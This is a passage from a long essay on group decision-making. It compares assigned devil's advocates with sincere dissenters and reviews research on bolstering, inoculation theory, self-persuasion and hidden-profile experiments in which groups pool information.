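George Ball, a senior State Department official in the 1960s, already held the view his colleagues assigned him to argue. Time's *Pentagon Papers* describes him as repeatedly warning that American policy in Vietnam was wrong. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist who worked at the State Department and the White House until 1966, saw how the government dealt with him and called it "the domestication of dissenters". In *How Could Vietnam Happen?*, Thomson (1968) writes that once Ball began to express doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become their devil's advocate on Vietnam. They asked him to speak from time to time and went on escalating the war. Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, and his colleagues that they had given his side a full hearing.

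Ball still believed his case and kept making it. The main change was that his colleagues now expected him to object, so he closely resembles Nemeth's third advocate. But Thomson was a critic of the war writing from memory, and he accepts that things might have got worse faster if Ball had kept quiet. President Johnson might also have rejected the advice whatever colleagues called Ball.

A defence lawyer has fewer of the six properties than Ball had. She may think her client is guilty, and she can't switch sides if the prosecutor convinces her. Everybody in court knows this, yet few people would want trials without her. One reason is that the jury must decide whether the prosecution has overcome her objections before it can convict. Another is that jurors are supposed to arrive with no opinion, so they have no position to bolster, whereas Nemeth's participants had already chosen a low award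 when they read the advocate's messages.

When an objection is anonymous, the group knows that somebody meant it but not who. The newsletter Before the Meeting, whose writer promotes collecting doubts anonymously before meetings, calls such objections "authentic but inert". The person may believe the objection and have reached it alone, but the others never see her defend it or risk anything for it. The writer assumes that because an anonymous doubt is sincere, groups won't bolster their views against it as they do against a staged one. That is plausible but untested. A group could also let an anonymous member answer rebuttals by typing, as Nemeth's dissenters could only type but were able to keep doing so.

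Nemeth explains in her interview with Schlitz that once the investment firm Finchwood Capital has researched a stock and decided to buy it, someone spends several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and then has to answer questions about it. The writer didn't reach this view independently and probably doesn't believe it, but Nemeth calls the exercise "like a clone of authentic dissent".

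This seems odd from Nemeth, because the devil's advocates in her own experiments failed even when they believed their case. The likely explanation is that her experiments measured the thoughts of people who listened to an advocate, while the memo is meant to change the thinking of the person who writes it. Someone who spends several days looking for reasons not to buy a stock could find a real one, and would then have an authentic objection. But when Schlitz asked how the process had affected the firm's performance, Nemeth described the process and gave no results.

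The habitual contrarian raises the opposite problem. He chooses to object without being assigned to, he persists, and he may suffer badly for it. But his colleagues learn little from the fact that he objects, since he objects to almost everything. Suppose half of a company's plans are bad, and he opposes all the bad ones and nine in ten of the good ones. His objection raises the chance that a plan is bad from 50 percent to about 53 percent. An objection from a colleague who opposes six in ten of the bad plans and one in ten of the good ones raises it to about 86 percent, although she misses bad plans that he would have caught. His arguments may still be good, but his colleagues have to judge them almost entirely on their content.

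Nemeth doesn't have habitual objectors in mind when she defends dissenters. In The Second City's podcast *Charlan Nemeth* (2018), she said her book is about people who hold a different opinion from the majority, not "dissent for dissent's sake." Researchers are only beginning to study who objects by habit. In *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?*, McIntyre, Hales and Moon (2026) developed a 26-item questionnaire to measure the tendency, in four studies with 1,481 participants. The questionnaire could help show whether groups discount people who score highly.

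### Perceived and actual authenticity

The "authentic" dissenter in both 2001 experiments was also following a script. This limits what the experiments can show about sincerity, and the argument is easiest to check one step at a time:

1. Participants read the same words from the sincere critic and from the devil's advocates.
2. They believed different things about why the critic was objecting.
3. In reality, the researchers had written every critic's messages, so the sincere critic disagreed no more than the advocates did.
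4. The two kinds of critic still had different effects on participants' thinking.

The researchers never varied what the critic actually believed, so that can't have caused the difference. The effect therefore comes from perceived authenticity, and a critic can produce it without actually disagreeing with anyone.

Actual belief may still be useful. Believers might argue better or persist longer, but the experiment couldn't test this because its script gave every critic the same arguments and the same persistence. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people should hear arguments "from persons who actually believe them", because believers do their utmost and present the case in its most persuasive form. Mill also accepted a substitute. If an important truth has no opponents, he wrote, people must imagine some and give them the best arguments that a skilful devil's advocate could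 invent.

The experiments also don't show that looking sincere is enough, since the third advocate failed. The table sorts the critics in the second experiment by what participants knew about them and omits the advocate whose own view was unknown.

| | The experimenter asked her to object | Nobody asked her to object |
|---|---|---|
| Known to believe the objection | No benefit over the other advocates | More solutions, and more creative ones |
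| Known not to believe the objection | No benefit over the other advocates | Not tested |

The untested case, in which a colleague agrees with the plan but plays devil's advocate without being asked, is common in real meetings. If she did as well as the sincere dissenter, the benefit would come from people speaking unprompted. If she did no better than the assigned advocates, the benefit would depend on listeners thinking both that the critic means what she says and that she chose to say it.

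To measure what actual belief adds, researchers would need to reverse Nemeth's method by having some people argue for their real opinions and others secretly argue against theirs, while listeners assumed that everyone was sincere. Duran and Fusaroli (2017), in *Conversing with a devil's advocate*, did something close to this, but they studied how people move and speak together rather than how well they think.

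The analysis covered 46 pairs of American undergraduates who didn't know each other well. Each student first gave opinions on ten subjects, such as abortion and the death penalty. Each pair then had two eight-minute conversations, standing face to face. One conversation was honest. Before the other, the experimenter secretly told one student to argue the opposite of what he or she believed, and allowed three minutes to prepare. In 22 pairs the conversations were disagreements, so the secret advocate had to attack an opinion that both students shared. In the other 24 they were agreements, so the advocate had to pretend to share the partner's opinion.

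None of the partners reported suspecting deception. Afterwards, both students rated how close they felt to each other and how well they had understood each other, and these ratings were no different after deceptive conversations than after honest ones. Closeness did differ with whether the pair appeared to agree, averaging 4.34 on a six-point scale when they did and 3.75 when they did not.

Duran and Fusaroli did find some differences on video. They measured how closely the two students' head movements matched from moment to moment, using a correlation in which 0 means no match. It averaged 0.132 when a secret advocate was disagreeing and 0.069 in honest disagreements, but about 0.09 in agreements, whether or not one partner was lying. When one partner was lying, the pair also matched each other's speaking pace for longer stretches. Duran and Fusaroli think that people who are trying to seem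 sincere watch their partners more closely, especially in an argument, when the partner is least likely to believe them. A computer model using head movements told deceptive conversations from honest ones with 66 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

So listeners may have no reliable way to tell whether a stranger means what she says. Colleagues would be harder to fool because they remember what she has said before. The study also can't show whether the partners of secret advocates thought differently about abortion or the death penalty afterwards, which is the result that would matter most to a committee.

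### Why an assigned role might weaken an objection

Nemeth's own explanation is that you can't change the mind of someone who is playing a part. She writes in Spirituality & Health that people think about and interact with a critic differently when they know the critic is acting. They have a reason to work out why a sincere colleague objects and what might convince her, but with a devil's advocate they may as well list reasons for their own view.

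The third advocate is a problem for this explanation because she believed her case, so a good argument could in principle have changed her mind. Nemeth answers that listeners still know she is acting, even when her words match her beliefs. That may be true, but then the explanation depends less on whether anyone could persuade the critic than on how people treat someone assigned a role.

Ball's experience suggests another explanation. People may take the role as a sign that they needn't answer the advocate, and may feel that once she has spoken and they have listened, everyone has done their job. A sincere objector is harder to dismiss, because she will still be unhappy when the meeting ends and may refuse to support the decision.

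A devil's advocate may also lack the courage of an authentic dissenter, since she risks less when everyone knows that she is objecting on instructions. In *No guts, no glory*, Baron and Bellman (2006) had participants read a jury transcript in which four jurors argued for conviction and two for acquittal. In both studies, the two were more persuasive if they faced harassment, though in some cases only when their arguments were weak, perhaps because strong arguments can persuade people without a show of courage. But Baron and Bellman did not find that minorities made people think more carefully than majorities did. Courage may therefore win people over without producing the wider thinking that Nemeth values.

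The 2001 experiments don't show which of these explanations is right, because the experimenter's request changed several things at once. It made the critic seem harder to persuade, easier to ignore and less brave. Other experiments could test these separately. If Nemeth is right, an advocate should do better when the group knows that the advocate may drop the role as soon as someone convinces her. If the problem is that people feel free to ignore her, making the group answer each objection in writing should help. If the problem is that she seems less brave, she should do better when the others can see that she loses something by playing the role.

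### Callard's defence of the devil's advocate

The philosopher Agnes Callard begins an essay in The Point with her first contribution to a college class, in 1993. She argued that students shouldn't make points they don't believe, because conversation depends on trust and only people who are open about their views can learn from one another. The class agreed and banned devil's advocacy for the rest of the year. Callard was playing devil's advocate herself. The story fits Nemeth's experiments quite well, since the other students thought she meant it.

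Callard sincerely thinks that groups need devil's advocates to stop them drifting towards whatever most members want to believe. A group could also avoid this by asking an expert or running a prediction market, in which people bet on the answer, but then its members wouldn't have thought the question through. Callard thinks that some decisions, such as whether to punish a person, have to rest on reasons that the group itself understands and accepts, so the check has to come from inside the discussion. She describes the devil's advocate as "in the group but not of it", someone who takes part without trying to reach agreement.

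This defence doesn't require anybody to hold the advocate's view, which is there to test the group's. Nemeth wants a critic who makes the others think afresh, while Callard wants one who stops them from agreeing too easily. An advocate could prevent easy agreement without prompting fresh thought if the group had to deal with her objections before it decided. Callard's main examples, a defence lawyer and the Catholic Church's official critic of proposed saints, both work under formal rules. Ball had the role, but no rule obliged the president to answer him.

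Callard accepts that most devil's advocates have no such rules to restrain them and tend to go too far. Her examples include spiteful reviewers for academic journals, online trolls and herself in 1993, when she could have raised a few doubts about devil's advocacy but instead talked the whole class into banning it.

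## Why weak or assigned counterarguments can harden the original view

Callard persuaded her class because she argued well and the other students thought she meant it. A devil's advocate who argues badly, or whom nobody takes seriously, may leave members with more reasons for their plan and make them harder to persuade when somebody raises a better objection. Nemeth and colleagues found a sign of this in 2001, when a devil's advocate prompted more cognitive bolstering (thoughts supporting the initial view) than a sincere dissenter did.

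### How researchers detect bolstering

Bolstering means adding reasons for one's own view, while counterarguing means answering the challenge to it. Suppose a committee wants to close its library on Sundays, and the devil's advocate says that students need somewhere to study. A member who replies that the university library stays open on Sundays is counterarguing. A member who thinks of the money that closing would save is bolstering, because the saving doesn't address the students' need.

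Researchers detect bolstering by having people list their thoughts, as Nemeth did, and coding each thought for which side it supports and where it came from. Ideally the coders don't know which kind of critic each person faced. Here is an invented list from a committee member who wants to close on Sundays.

| Thought | Side | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone comes on Sundays. | For closing | Briefing paper |
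| Students need somewhere to study. | Against closing | Devil's advocate |
| Students can use the university library. | For closing | Her own |
| The savings would pay for new computers. | For closing | Her own |
| Staff would like a free weekend. | For closing | Her own |
| Some parents can only bring their children on Sundays. | Against closing | Her own |

The coders record the source because someone who repeats the advocate's point hasn't necessarily thought about it. Of this member's four original thoughts, three favour closing and one opposes it. The thoughts about the computers and the free weekend are bolstering, but the one about the university library answers the advocate. Coding only for side and source can't separate bolstering from rebuttal, so a count of supportive thoughts may include some fair rebuttals.

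Her list alone doesn't show that the objection hardened her view, because she wanted to close the library before anyone objected. Researchers need to compare it with lists from similar people who heard no objection.

A group should trust a plan more after it survives a hard test, but it can become overconfident if it mistakes an easy test for a hard one. Suppose half of all plans have a serious flaw. A thorough critic finds the flaw in 80 percent of the bad plans, a half-hearted critic finds it in 20 percent, and neither ever reports a flaw that isn't there. When the critic finds nothing, the chance that the plan is sound rises from 50 to 83 percent if the critic was thorough, but only to 56 percent if she was half-hearted. A committee that feels 83 percent sure after hearing the half-hearted critic is therefore overconfident, even if every member answered her honestly.

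### Inoculation theory

*The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (McGuire, 1961) starts from the idea that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them. They stay confident but get no practice at defending those beliefs, much as someone raised in a germ-free room never builds immunity. The psychologist William McGuire expected this to be especially true of "cultural truisms", beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as that everyone should brush their teeth after every meal.

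Inoculation makes a belief more resistant to later attack by first exposing its holder to weak counterarguments. It works in three steps:

1. The person meets an argument against her belief, or a warning that one is coming, and realises that the belief is open to attack. Researchers call this threat.
2. She practises refuting. She reads weak arguments against the belief along with answers to them, or works out the answers herself.
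3. When a stronger attack comes, she has a motive to resist it and some material to resist it with.

More threat doesn't necessarily bring more resistance. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* describes threat as a threshold, so a person needs only enough to start defending her view, and just encountering a counterargument may provide that.

McGuire and Papageorgis published the first test of inoculation in 1961. According to *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023), students worked with weak counterarguments and refutations for some of four truisms, worked with supporting reasons for others, and did nothing for the rest. A few days later they read a strong attack. The inoculated beliefs, those for which students had worked with counterarguments and refutations, changed least. McGuire and Papageorgis left out many of the statistics that journals now expect, so Fransen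 and colleagues had to estimate the effect sizes. Their cautious estimates, in Cohen's f, were 0.34 for inoculation against supporting reasons and 0.43 for inoculation against no treatment. Researchers usually call 0.25 medium and 0.40 large.

In his companion experiment, McGuire gave 168 students at the University of Illinois short messages about four health truisms, supposedly to test their analytic ability. The table shows how strongly they believed the truisms afterwards, on a scale where 15 is complete agreement.

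| What the students read | Average belief |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.44 |
| A strong attack only | 9.94 |
| Supporting reasons, then an attack | 10.54 |
| Refutations, then an attack using the same arguments | 12.16 |
| Refutations, then an attack using new arguments | 9.96 |
| Refutations and supporting reasons, then an attack using new arguments | 11.25 |

Refutations alone protected the students almost completely against arguments they had already seen answered, but gave them no protection against new ones. McGuire cites other experiments in which refutations gave some protection against new arguments, though less than against familiar ones. Adding supporting reasons to the refutations helped a good deal. Whether students read the defence before or after the attack made little difference.

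A devil's advocate may harden a team more against the arguments she raises than against new ones. Suppose she says, without much evidence, that a supplier may deliver late, and the team answers her. If an engineer later brings proof that the supplier is failing, the team may feel that it has already dealt with deliveries. If the engineer raises a safety problem instead, the earlier rebuttal should help the plan much less. Members who also bolster their plan by thinking of new reasons for it could resist both arguments about equally well, because answering the advocate and bolstering together resemble the combined defence in McGuire's experiment.

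### Replications and large tests

Fransen and colleagues repeated the original experiment with 679 students at three Dutch universities, using a 1961 truism about antibiotics and a new one about investing in education. The strong attack came two to seven days after the first session. On the 15-point scale, belief fell by 1.40 points among inoculated students, 2.22 among students who had read nothing and 2.40 among those who had read supporting reasons. Inoculation was more protective than reading nothing (effect size 0.21) or reading supporting reasons (0.26). For antibiotics alone, though, it was not reliably better than reading nothing.

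A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which Fransen and colleagues cite, found an average effect of about 0.21 compared with no treatment but only 0.11 compared with supporting reasons. Only about half of its studies made the second comparison. Rains also worked on the Dutch replication, so the two teams overlap.

Recent large studies have mostly tested whether inoculation protects people from misinformation, with mixed results. Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, gave 6,816 people either no protection or one of six short texts, such as a reminder of how many climate scientists agree. Everyone in these groups then saw 20 real climate disinformation messages from Twitter. Five of the six texts made people more motivated to resist persuasion, but the researchers found almost no evidence that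 any protected them. The texts were mostly general reminders and did not rebut the messages one by one, as McGuire's refutations would have.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that inoculation through games and videos made people better at telling reliable from unreliable news without making them more suspicious of news in general. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* cites another meta-analysis, by Lu and colleagues, that found a modest improvement in the same skill. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, found that boosters aimed at memory made the resistance last longer.

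Games and videos of this kind usually teach people to spot manipulation, which, as Fransen and colleagues point out, is a different process from strengthening a particular belief. It is also close to the opposite of hardening, since someone who judges arguments better should accept a good one. Even the replication of McGuire's method can't show whether inoculated people would resist a sound argument, because the researchers made up the attacks. Unlike the students in that study, a committee that holds firm may be rejecting a true claim.

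### From inoculation to the devil's advocate

The case that an assigned advocate inoculates a group has five steps, with very different amounts of evidence behind them.

1. *The objection is weak, or members treat it as a routine.* Nemeth's experiments suggest that the same words have less effect when they come from an appointed critic, but her groups were simulated. The idea that assigned critics also argue less forcefully rests on observation, not on an experiment.
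2. *Members answer it easily and think of further reasons for their plan.* The thought lists from 2001 support this, at least in comparison with a sincere dissenter. Each participant wrote her list alone, so they don't show what a committee would say aloud.
3. *Having produced those reasons, members find it harder to change their minds.* This is an inference from individuals. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis of 52 samples with 6,878 people, found that corrections worked less well when people had come up with reasons for the false belief themselves.
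4. *They resist a better objection later.* The support comes mainly from individuals reading essays. Quereshi and Strauss (1980), in *Immunization of a controverted belief through group discussion*, tested something close to it in groups and got a mixed result.
5. *The group keeps a plan it should have changed.* This is also an inference. None of these experiments followed a group from a feeble objection to a bad decision.

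Quereshi and Strauss used a disputed belief instead of a truism. People who had to defend it in a group discussion against a written attack showed more resistance than a control group, but no more than people who discussed the belief without any attack. The discussion alone may therefore have produced the resistance, which would fit the finding that like-minded groups become more one-sided when they talk. If so, a weak devil's advocate might harden a group's view no more than an ordinary meeting would.

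Inoculation research doesn't support the claim, often made as part of this argument, that members leave the meeting more confident. Immediately after the first session, Fransen and colleagues' inoculated students believed the truisms slightly less than students who had read supporting reasons, averaging 12.91 against 13.38. McGuire also found that supporting reasons raised belief the most at first but protected it the least. A manager who asks members how sure they are after the advocate has spoken could therefore miss the hardening, which would appear only when somebody objects again.

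Inoculation begins with threat, but an advocate whom nobody takes seriously may not make anyone feel that the plan is vulnerable. Any hardening would then have to come mainly from bolstering. A poor objection might even inoculate a group better if it came from a sincere colleague rather than an appointed critic, since the group would feel that they had to answer it.

Few plans are truisms. When Fransen and colleagues piloted McGuire's original truisms on Dutch students, average scores ranged from 6.25 to 11.73, and none reached the 13 that the researchers required. A plan that a like-minded committee has never argued about probably comes closest to a truism in McGuire's sense. If some members already have doubts, the advocate may bring them out before anyone has a chance to bolster the original view.

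### When an advocate moves the group

The main evidence against this argument is that assigned critics have sometimes made groups more open. In the experiment with 201 employees and managers in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, devil's advocacy made the search for information less one-sided. If it had hardened the groups' views, they should have asked for even more material supporting their own side. In a study by Schweiger and colleagues, MBA students also did better with a devil's advocate than when they decided by consensus.

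In the MBA groups, planners had to deal with a full critique before the group decided, so they couldn't just answer one feeble point. That requirement may matter most. Strong arguments move even people who have a defence. McGuire's attack lowered undefended beliefs by 2.50 points out of 15, and in all 14 conditions that combined a defence with an attack, belief ended below the level of students who had read nothing. The students did not know that researchers had written the attacks purely as propaganda, so this is evidence about the strength of an argument, not about an advocate who everyone knows is playing a part.

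A direct test would take two meetings. At the first, an assigned advocate would raise a weak objection in some groups and a strong one in others. In a third set of groups, a seemingly sincere member would raise a weak objection, and a fourth set would hear no objection. A week later, a seemingly sincere member of every group would raise the same serious flaw. If groups that had rejected the advocate's weak objection changed their plans as often as groups that had heard none, the inoculation argument would be wrong. If they changed their plans less often, researchers could compare them with the groups that had heard a weak sincere objection to see whether the assigned role or the weakness of the objection had made them more resistant.

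### What arguing a side does to the advocate

The advocate usually spends more time on the opposing view than anyone else in the room and may come to believe it, which psychologists call self-persuasion. In *Self-Generated Persuasion*, Briñol, McCaslin and Petty (2012) distinguish between people who think up arguments to convince someone else, as in role-play, and people who try to convince themselves. A devil's advocate normally tries to convince others, while the analyst at Finchwood Capital who writes a memo against buying a stock probably does some of both.

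*Devil's advocate or advocate of oneself* (2001) reports four studies of how arguing for a position changes the advocate's own attitude. The researchers varied whether a majority or a minority supported the position. People who argued for what they already believed persuaded themselves more when the majority was on their side. People who argued against their own view persuaded themselves more when only a minority held the position they defended. Participants produced about the same number and kind of arguments in either case, so better arguments can't explain the difference.

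The researchers thought people were swayed by how similar they felt to those they spoke for, and they varied this similarity directly in the last two studies. Arguing for their own group persuaded people more when that group was the majority, while arguing for an outside group persuaded them more when it was a minority, apparently because a minority seemed less threatening.

In the studies, devil's advocates persuaded themselves more when they argued for a minority view they didn't hold. An advocate in a nearly unanimous committee is in that position, so she could finish the meeting as a real dissenter. Her colleagues may not notice, since they have been told to expect objections from her. But the studies compared one kind of advocacy with another, so a manager can't use them to predict how often an advocate will change her mind.

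One explanation for self-persuasion is cognitive dissonance, a term Leon Festinger coined in the 1950s. He thought that people find conflicting thoughts uncomfortable and try to reconcile them. Suppose a student opposes a policy but writes an essay in favour of it. If she chose to write it, she can't easily excuse the conflict, so she may come round to the policy. If someone made her write it, she has an excuse and can keep her opinion. The theory therefore predicts that a committee's devil's advocate will persuade herself more if she volunteers than if the chairman appoints her.

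In 1983 Croyle and Cooper found this pattern when students wrote in favour of banning alcohol on campus, but they had only ten people in each condition. The Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* describes a much larger test, in which 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited nearly 4,900 students. Most of the laboratories told students that their university was thinking of raising tuition fees. The experimenters told some students to write in favour of the increase and let others choose whether to do so. A control group suggested other topics for the university to look into.

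Students who had a choice changed their attitudes no more than students who didn't, but both groups ended up less hostile to higher fees than the control group. Willem Sleegers, one of the project's leaders, thinks this tends to support the core of dissonance theory. It also fits a simpler explanation, that students found some of their own arguments convincing. An effect of choice would have helped to tell the two explanations apart, but none appeared.

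Critics of the replication think even the students given no choice may have felt free, since they rated their freedom at about the midpoint of the scale, higher than in most earlier studies. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, reply that nine earlier studies had even higher ratings and still reported support for dissonance theory. They also list about a hundred earlier experiments, most with fewer than 25 people per condition, compared with more than 1,200 in theirs. They don't claim to have disproved the theory, since they tested only one way of producing dissonance.

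The dispute about choice matters for committees because an employee whose boss appoints her as critic may feel much less free than a student who signed up for a study. For now, there is no good reason to expect the role to affect volunteers more than people assigned to it. The students answered the questions about fees soon after writing, so the replication can't show whether an advocate would still have doubts about the plan a week after the meeting.

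## Dissent and the sharing of information that only one member holds

A devil's advocate can argue only from what she knows, even if she comes to believe her own case, and other members of the group often know things that she doesn't. The finance director knows how much cash is left and an engineer knows about a fault in the prototype, and the right decision may depend on combining the two facts. Psychologists study this problem with a hidden profile, a decision task in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each holds alone.

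### Choosing a pilot

For their 2006 experiment, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues wrote a case in which a committee of three has to hire a long-distance pilot for an airline. Each of the four candidates has ten attributes. Some are strengths, such as being able to concentrate for long periods, and others are weaknesses, such as being a know-it-all. Candidate C has 7 strengths and 3 weaknesses. Candidates A, B and D each have 4 strengths and 6 weaknesses.

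No member saw all of this. The researchers told all three members about C's three weaknesses but only one of its strengths, and divided the other six strengths among them, two each. For each rival, they told everyone the four strengths but gave each member only two of the six weaknesses.

| | Candidate C | Each rival (A, B or D) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that all three members have | 1 strength, 3 weaknesses | 4 strengths, 0 weaknesses |
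| Facts that only one member has | 6 strengths, 0 weaknesses | 0 strengths, 6 weaknesses |
| What each member sees | 1 + 2 = 3 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 4 strengths, 0 + 2 = 2 weaknesses |
| What the group knows altogether | 1 + 6 = 7 strengths, 3 weaknesses | 4 strengths, 0 + 6 = 6 weaknesses |

Each member therefore has good reason to prefer a rival, at 4 to 2, over C, at 3 to 3. When students worked on the case alone, 62 of 71 chose C if they had all the facts, but only 9 of 83 did if they had one member's share. A committee could find the right answer if its members told each other everything they knew.

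### Why groups miss the best option

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had groups of four students choose the best of three candidates for student body president. When every member had all the facts, 83 percent of the groups chose the best candidate. When the same facts were split into a hidden profile, in which no member's share showed which candidate was best, 18 percent did, although the experimenters had warned everyone that other members might know things they didn't.

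Discussion made some groups' choices worse. In one version of the hidden profile, 61 percent of the students preferred an inferior candidate before the discussion and 75 percent did afterwards.

Groups fail at these tasks partly because members say whom they prefer, notice that they more or less agree, and settle on a candidate before anyone has gone through the facts. Since most of them begin with the wrong preference, even a fair vote gives the wrong answer. In the pilot experiment, one like-minded group compared preferences, saw that they matched and made its choice without mentioning a single fact about any candidate.

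Groups that discuss the facts tend to discuss the ones everybody already has. This is partly a matter of probability. If each of three members has a one in three chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that only one of them knows has a 33 percent chance of coming up, while a fact that all three know has a 70 percent chance. In the pilot experiment, groups with a hidden profile mentioned 79 percent of the shared facts and 55 percent of the unshared ones. People also prefer to mention facts that support their own choice. A member who likes Candidate A has little reason to bring up the two weaknesses of A that only she knows about, even though the others need to hear them.

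Sharing the facts may still not be enough for a good decision. Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, cites experiments in which people thought a fact more important and accurate if others in the group also had it, and more credible if it supported their existing preference. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* offers another explanation, which is that people can mistake repetition for evidence. If three colleagues mention the same weakness of C, it may feel like three reasons against C instead of one.

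*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues, who found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to make the best decision than groups whose members all had the same information. In *Information Sharing and Team Performance*, Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups and found that teams that shared more information performed better, across all the types of task and measures of performance they examined. But teams shared less when their members' knowledge overlapped less, which is when they had the most to gain from sharing.

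### Disagreement among people who are all wrong

Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help. They gave out the facts in some hidden-profile groups so that all four members would lean towards the same inferior candidate, and in others so that two would lean towards one inferior candidate and two towards another. Twelve percent of the divided groups chose the best candidate, compared with 24 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. All seven hidden-profile groups that chose the best candidate happened to include at least two people who had preferred that candidate from the start.

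This was a weak test, because the students didn't always form the preferences the researchers had planned. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues report that the intended mix of preferences appeared in at most 15 of the 57 groups. In their own experiment, they therefore asked people for their preferences before putting them into groups.

The more the members of a group disagree, the more likely it is that one of them is right, so a group with dissent may do better only because one member already has the answer. This problem had troubled earlier research. The pilot case avoids it by having four candidates and only three members, so all three can disagree without any of them preferring C, the right choice.

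The researchers had 447 students memorise their share of the facts and privately name a favourite candidate, then sorted them into groups of three. The dissenters had received the same amount and kind of information as the others and differed only in how they had judged it. The experimenters told each group that its members had partly different information and that one candidate was clearly the best. The group had to reach a unanimous decision without notes. Technical problems with the recordings of 14 groups left 135 groups.

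| Members of the group | Groups that chose Candidate C |
|---|---|
| All had every fact | 19 of 19 (100%) |
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Disagreed, and all preferred wrong candidates | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Disagreed, and one preferred C | 26 of 42 (62%) |

The rise from 7 to 26 percent is the most interesting result because nobody in those groups initially preferred the right answer, C. If groups merely chose among their members' initial preferences, none of them could have picked it.

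The result is also fragile. The researchers' test gave a p-value of .044, which means that a difference at least this large would turn up about 4 percent of the time if dissent had no effect. That is just under the usual cut-off of 5 percent. Fisher's exact test, which many statisticians prefer for small numbers, gives about 6.5 percent. If one more of the like-minded groups had chosen C, the researchers' test would have given about 11 percent. So the experiment offers some evidence that wrong dissenters help, but it would be unwise to rely on the size of the benefit.

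The evidence that a dissenter helps when he prefers the right candidate is much stronger (p = .001). His success is still a little surprising, because he was alone in preferring C and couldn't prove his case, since he too had seen three strengths and three weaknesses. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues think the proof emerged during the discussion, as other members added strengths of C that the dissenter hadn't known about. But the researchers could form these groups only when somebody happened to prefer C, so the dissenters may have been unusually good judges.

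Groups made the right decision about equally often whether one person disagreed with the other two (44 percent) or all three disagreed with one another (43 percent).

The experimenters also let the pilot committees know that their task had a provably correct answer, which is help that real committees rarely get. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that groups may overlook fewer unshared facts if they believe such an answer exists. A real committee, by contrast, may stop as soon as it finds a candidate everyone can accept.

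### What the disagreement changed

The researchers videotaped the discussions and counted which facts came up. Groups with any kind of dissent talked for an average of 26 minutes, compared with 15 for like-minded groups. The dissenting groups mentioned 71 percent of the available facts instead of 54 percent, and repeated facts about twice as often. Their discussions were also less biased towards shared facts and towards facts that suited the speaker. On a scale where .50 is balanced, dissenting groups averaged .55 and like-minded groups .63.

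Schulz-Hardt and colleagues explain the benefit of wrong dissenters as a chain:

1. Members who disagree can't settle on a candidate immediately, so they argue for longer and mention more facts.
2. Some of those facts are about C, although nobody came in wanting C.
3. The more the group hears about C, the more likely it is to notice that C is the best.

The researchers used mediation analysis to test whether dissent affected decisions by changing the discussion. Groups with wrong dissenters mentioned 58 percent of the facts about C, compared with 46 percent in like-minded groups. Once the researchers controlled for how much a group said about C, dissent no longer predicted its decision. Similarly, once they controlled for how thoroughly a group discussed the other three candidates, dissent no longer predicted how much it said about C. A less biased discussion helped too, but the amount of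 discussion mattered more.

A dissenter who preferred C kept bringing it up, and his group mentioned 77 percent of the facts about C.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that dissent had an effect. The researchers decided which groups contained dissent, but not how long the groups talked, so the links between discussion and decisions are correlations. A group that has begun to see C's merits will say more about C. In some earlier studies, researchers got groups to discuss more without clearly improving their decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues acknowledge this, and argue that a longer discussion helps only if it is also less biased.

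In groups split two against one, the lone dissenter and the other two members shared information in much the same way. This doesn't fit Nemeth's account of divergent thinking, in which a minority mainly changes how the majority thinks. A group of three may be too small for anyone to feel like part of a majority, and members may have switched sides during the discussion.

### Other tests of the same idea

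Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2001) had already run a similar experiment, reported in *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups*, in which groups of three chose one of three candidates for a professorship. None of the like-minded groups made the best choice, compared with 5 percent of groups with one dissenter and 50 percent of groups in which all three members disagreed. But when all three members prefer different candidates, one of them must prefer the best candidate. The 50 percent is therefore best compared with the result for the pilot groups in which all three members disagreed and one preferred C, 59 percent of which made the best choice.

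The single dissenter did far worse in the professorship study than in the pilot study. This may be because the best professor had a smaller lead, with 6 points in favour and 3 against, while the others had 3 of each. A group would have to mention more of its facts before that lead became obvious, and one dissenter may not have kept the discussion going long enough.

Klocke used a modified version of the pilot case with 30 groups of people who already knew one another. He gave members different facts so that they would either agree on a wrong candidate or each prefer a different wrong one. Twenty of the groups first received training. In one exercise, each member had a rack of jigsaw pieces that the others couldn't see, and the group could finish the puzzle only with pieces that one person held. In the other, each member built a house in their own colour, and then the group had to build one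 together, which was possible only in a colour nobody had used. The experimenter explained how each puzzle resembled a group decision.

The training led groups to mention more facts in discussion, but not to make better decisions. Dissent made no reliable difference across all 30 groups. It seemed to improve decisions among the ten untrained groups, but only by a looser statistical standard than usual, so this barely counts as a replication.

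Klocke's results also cast some doubt on the idea that fuller discussion leads to better decisions. The number of facts a group mentioned had almost no correlation with the quality of its decision. Groups did better when their members took seriously the facts that only one person had and the facts that counted against their own preferred option. With so few groups, Klocke could easily have missed a moderate effect of discussion. Still, if nobody is willing to change their mind, a chairman who asks everyone to report what they know may lengthen the meeting without changing the decision.

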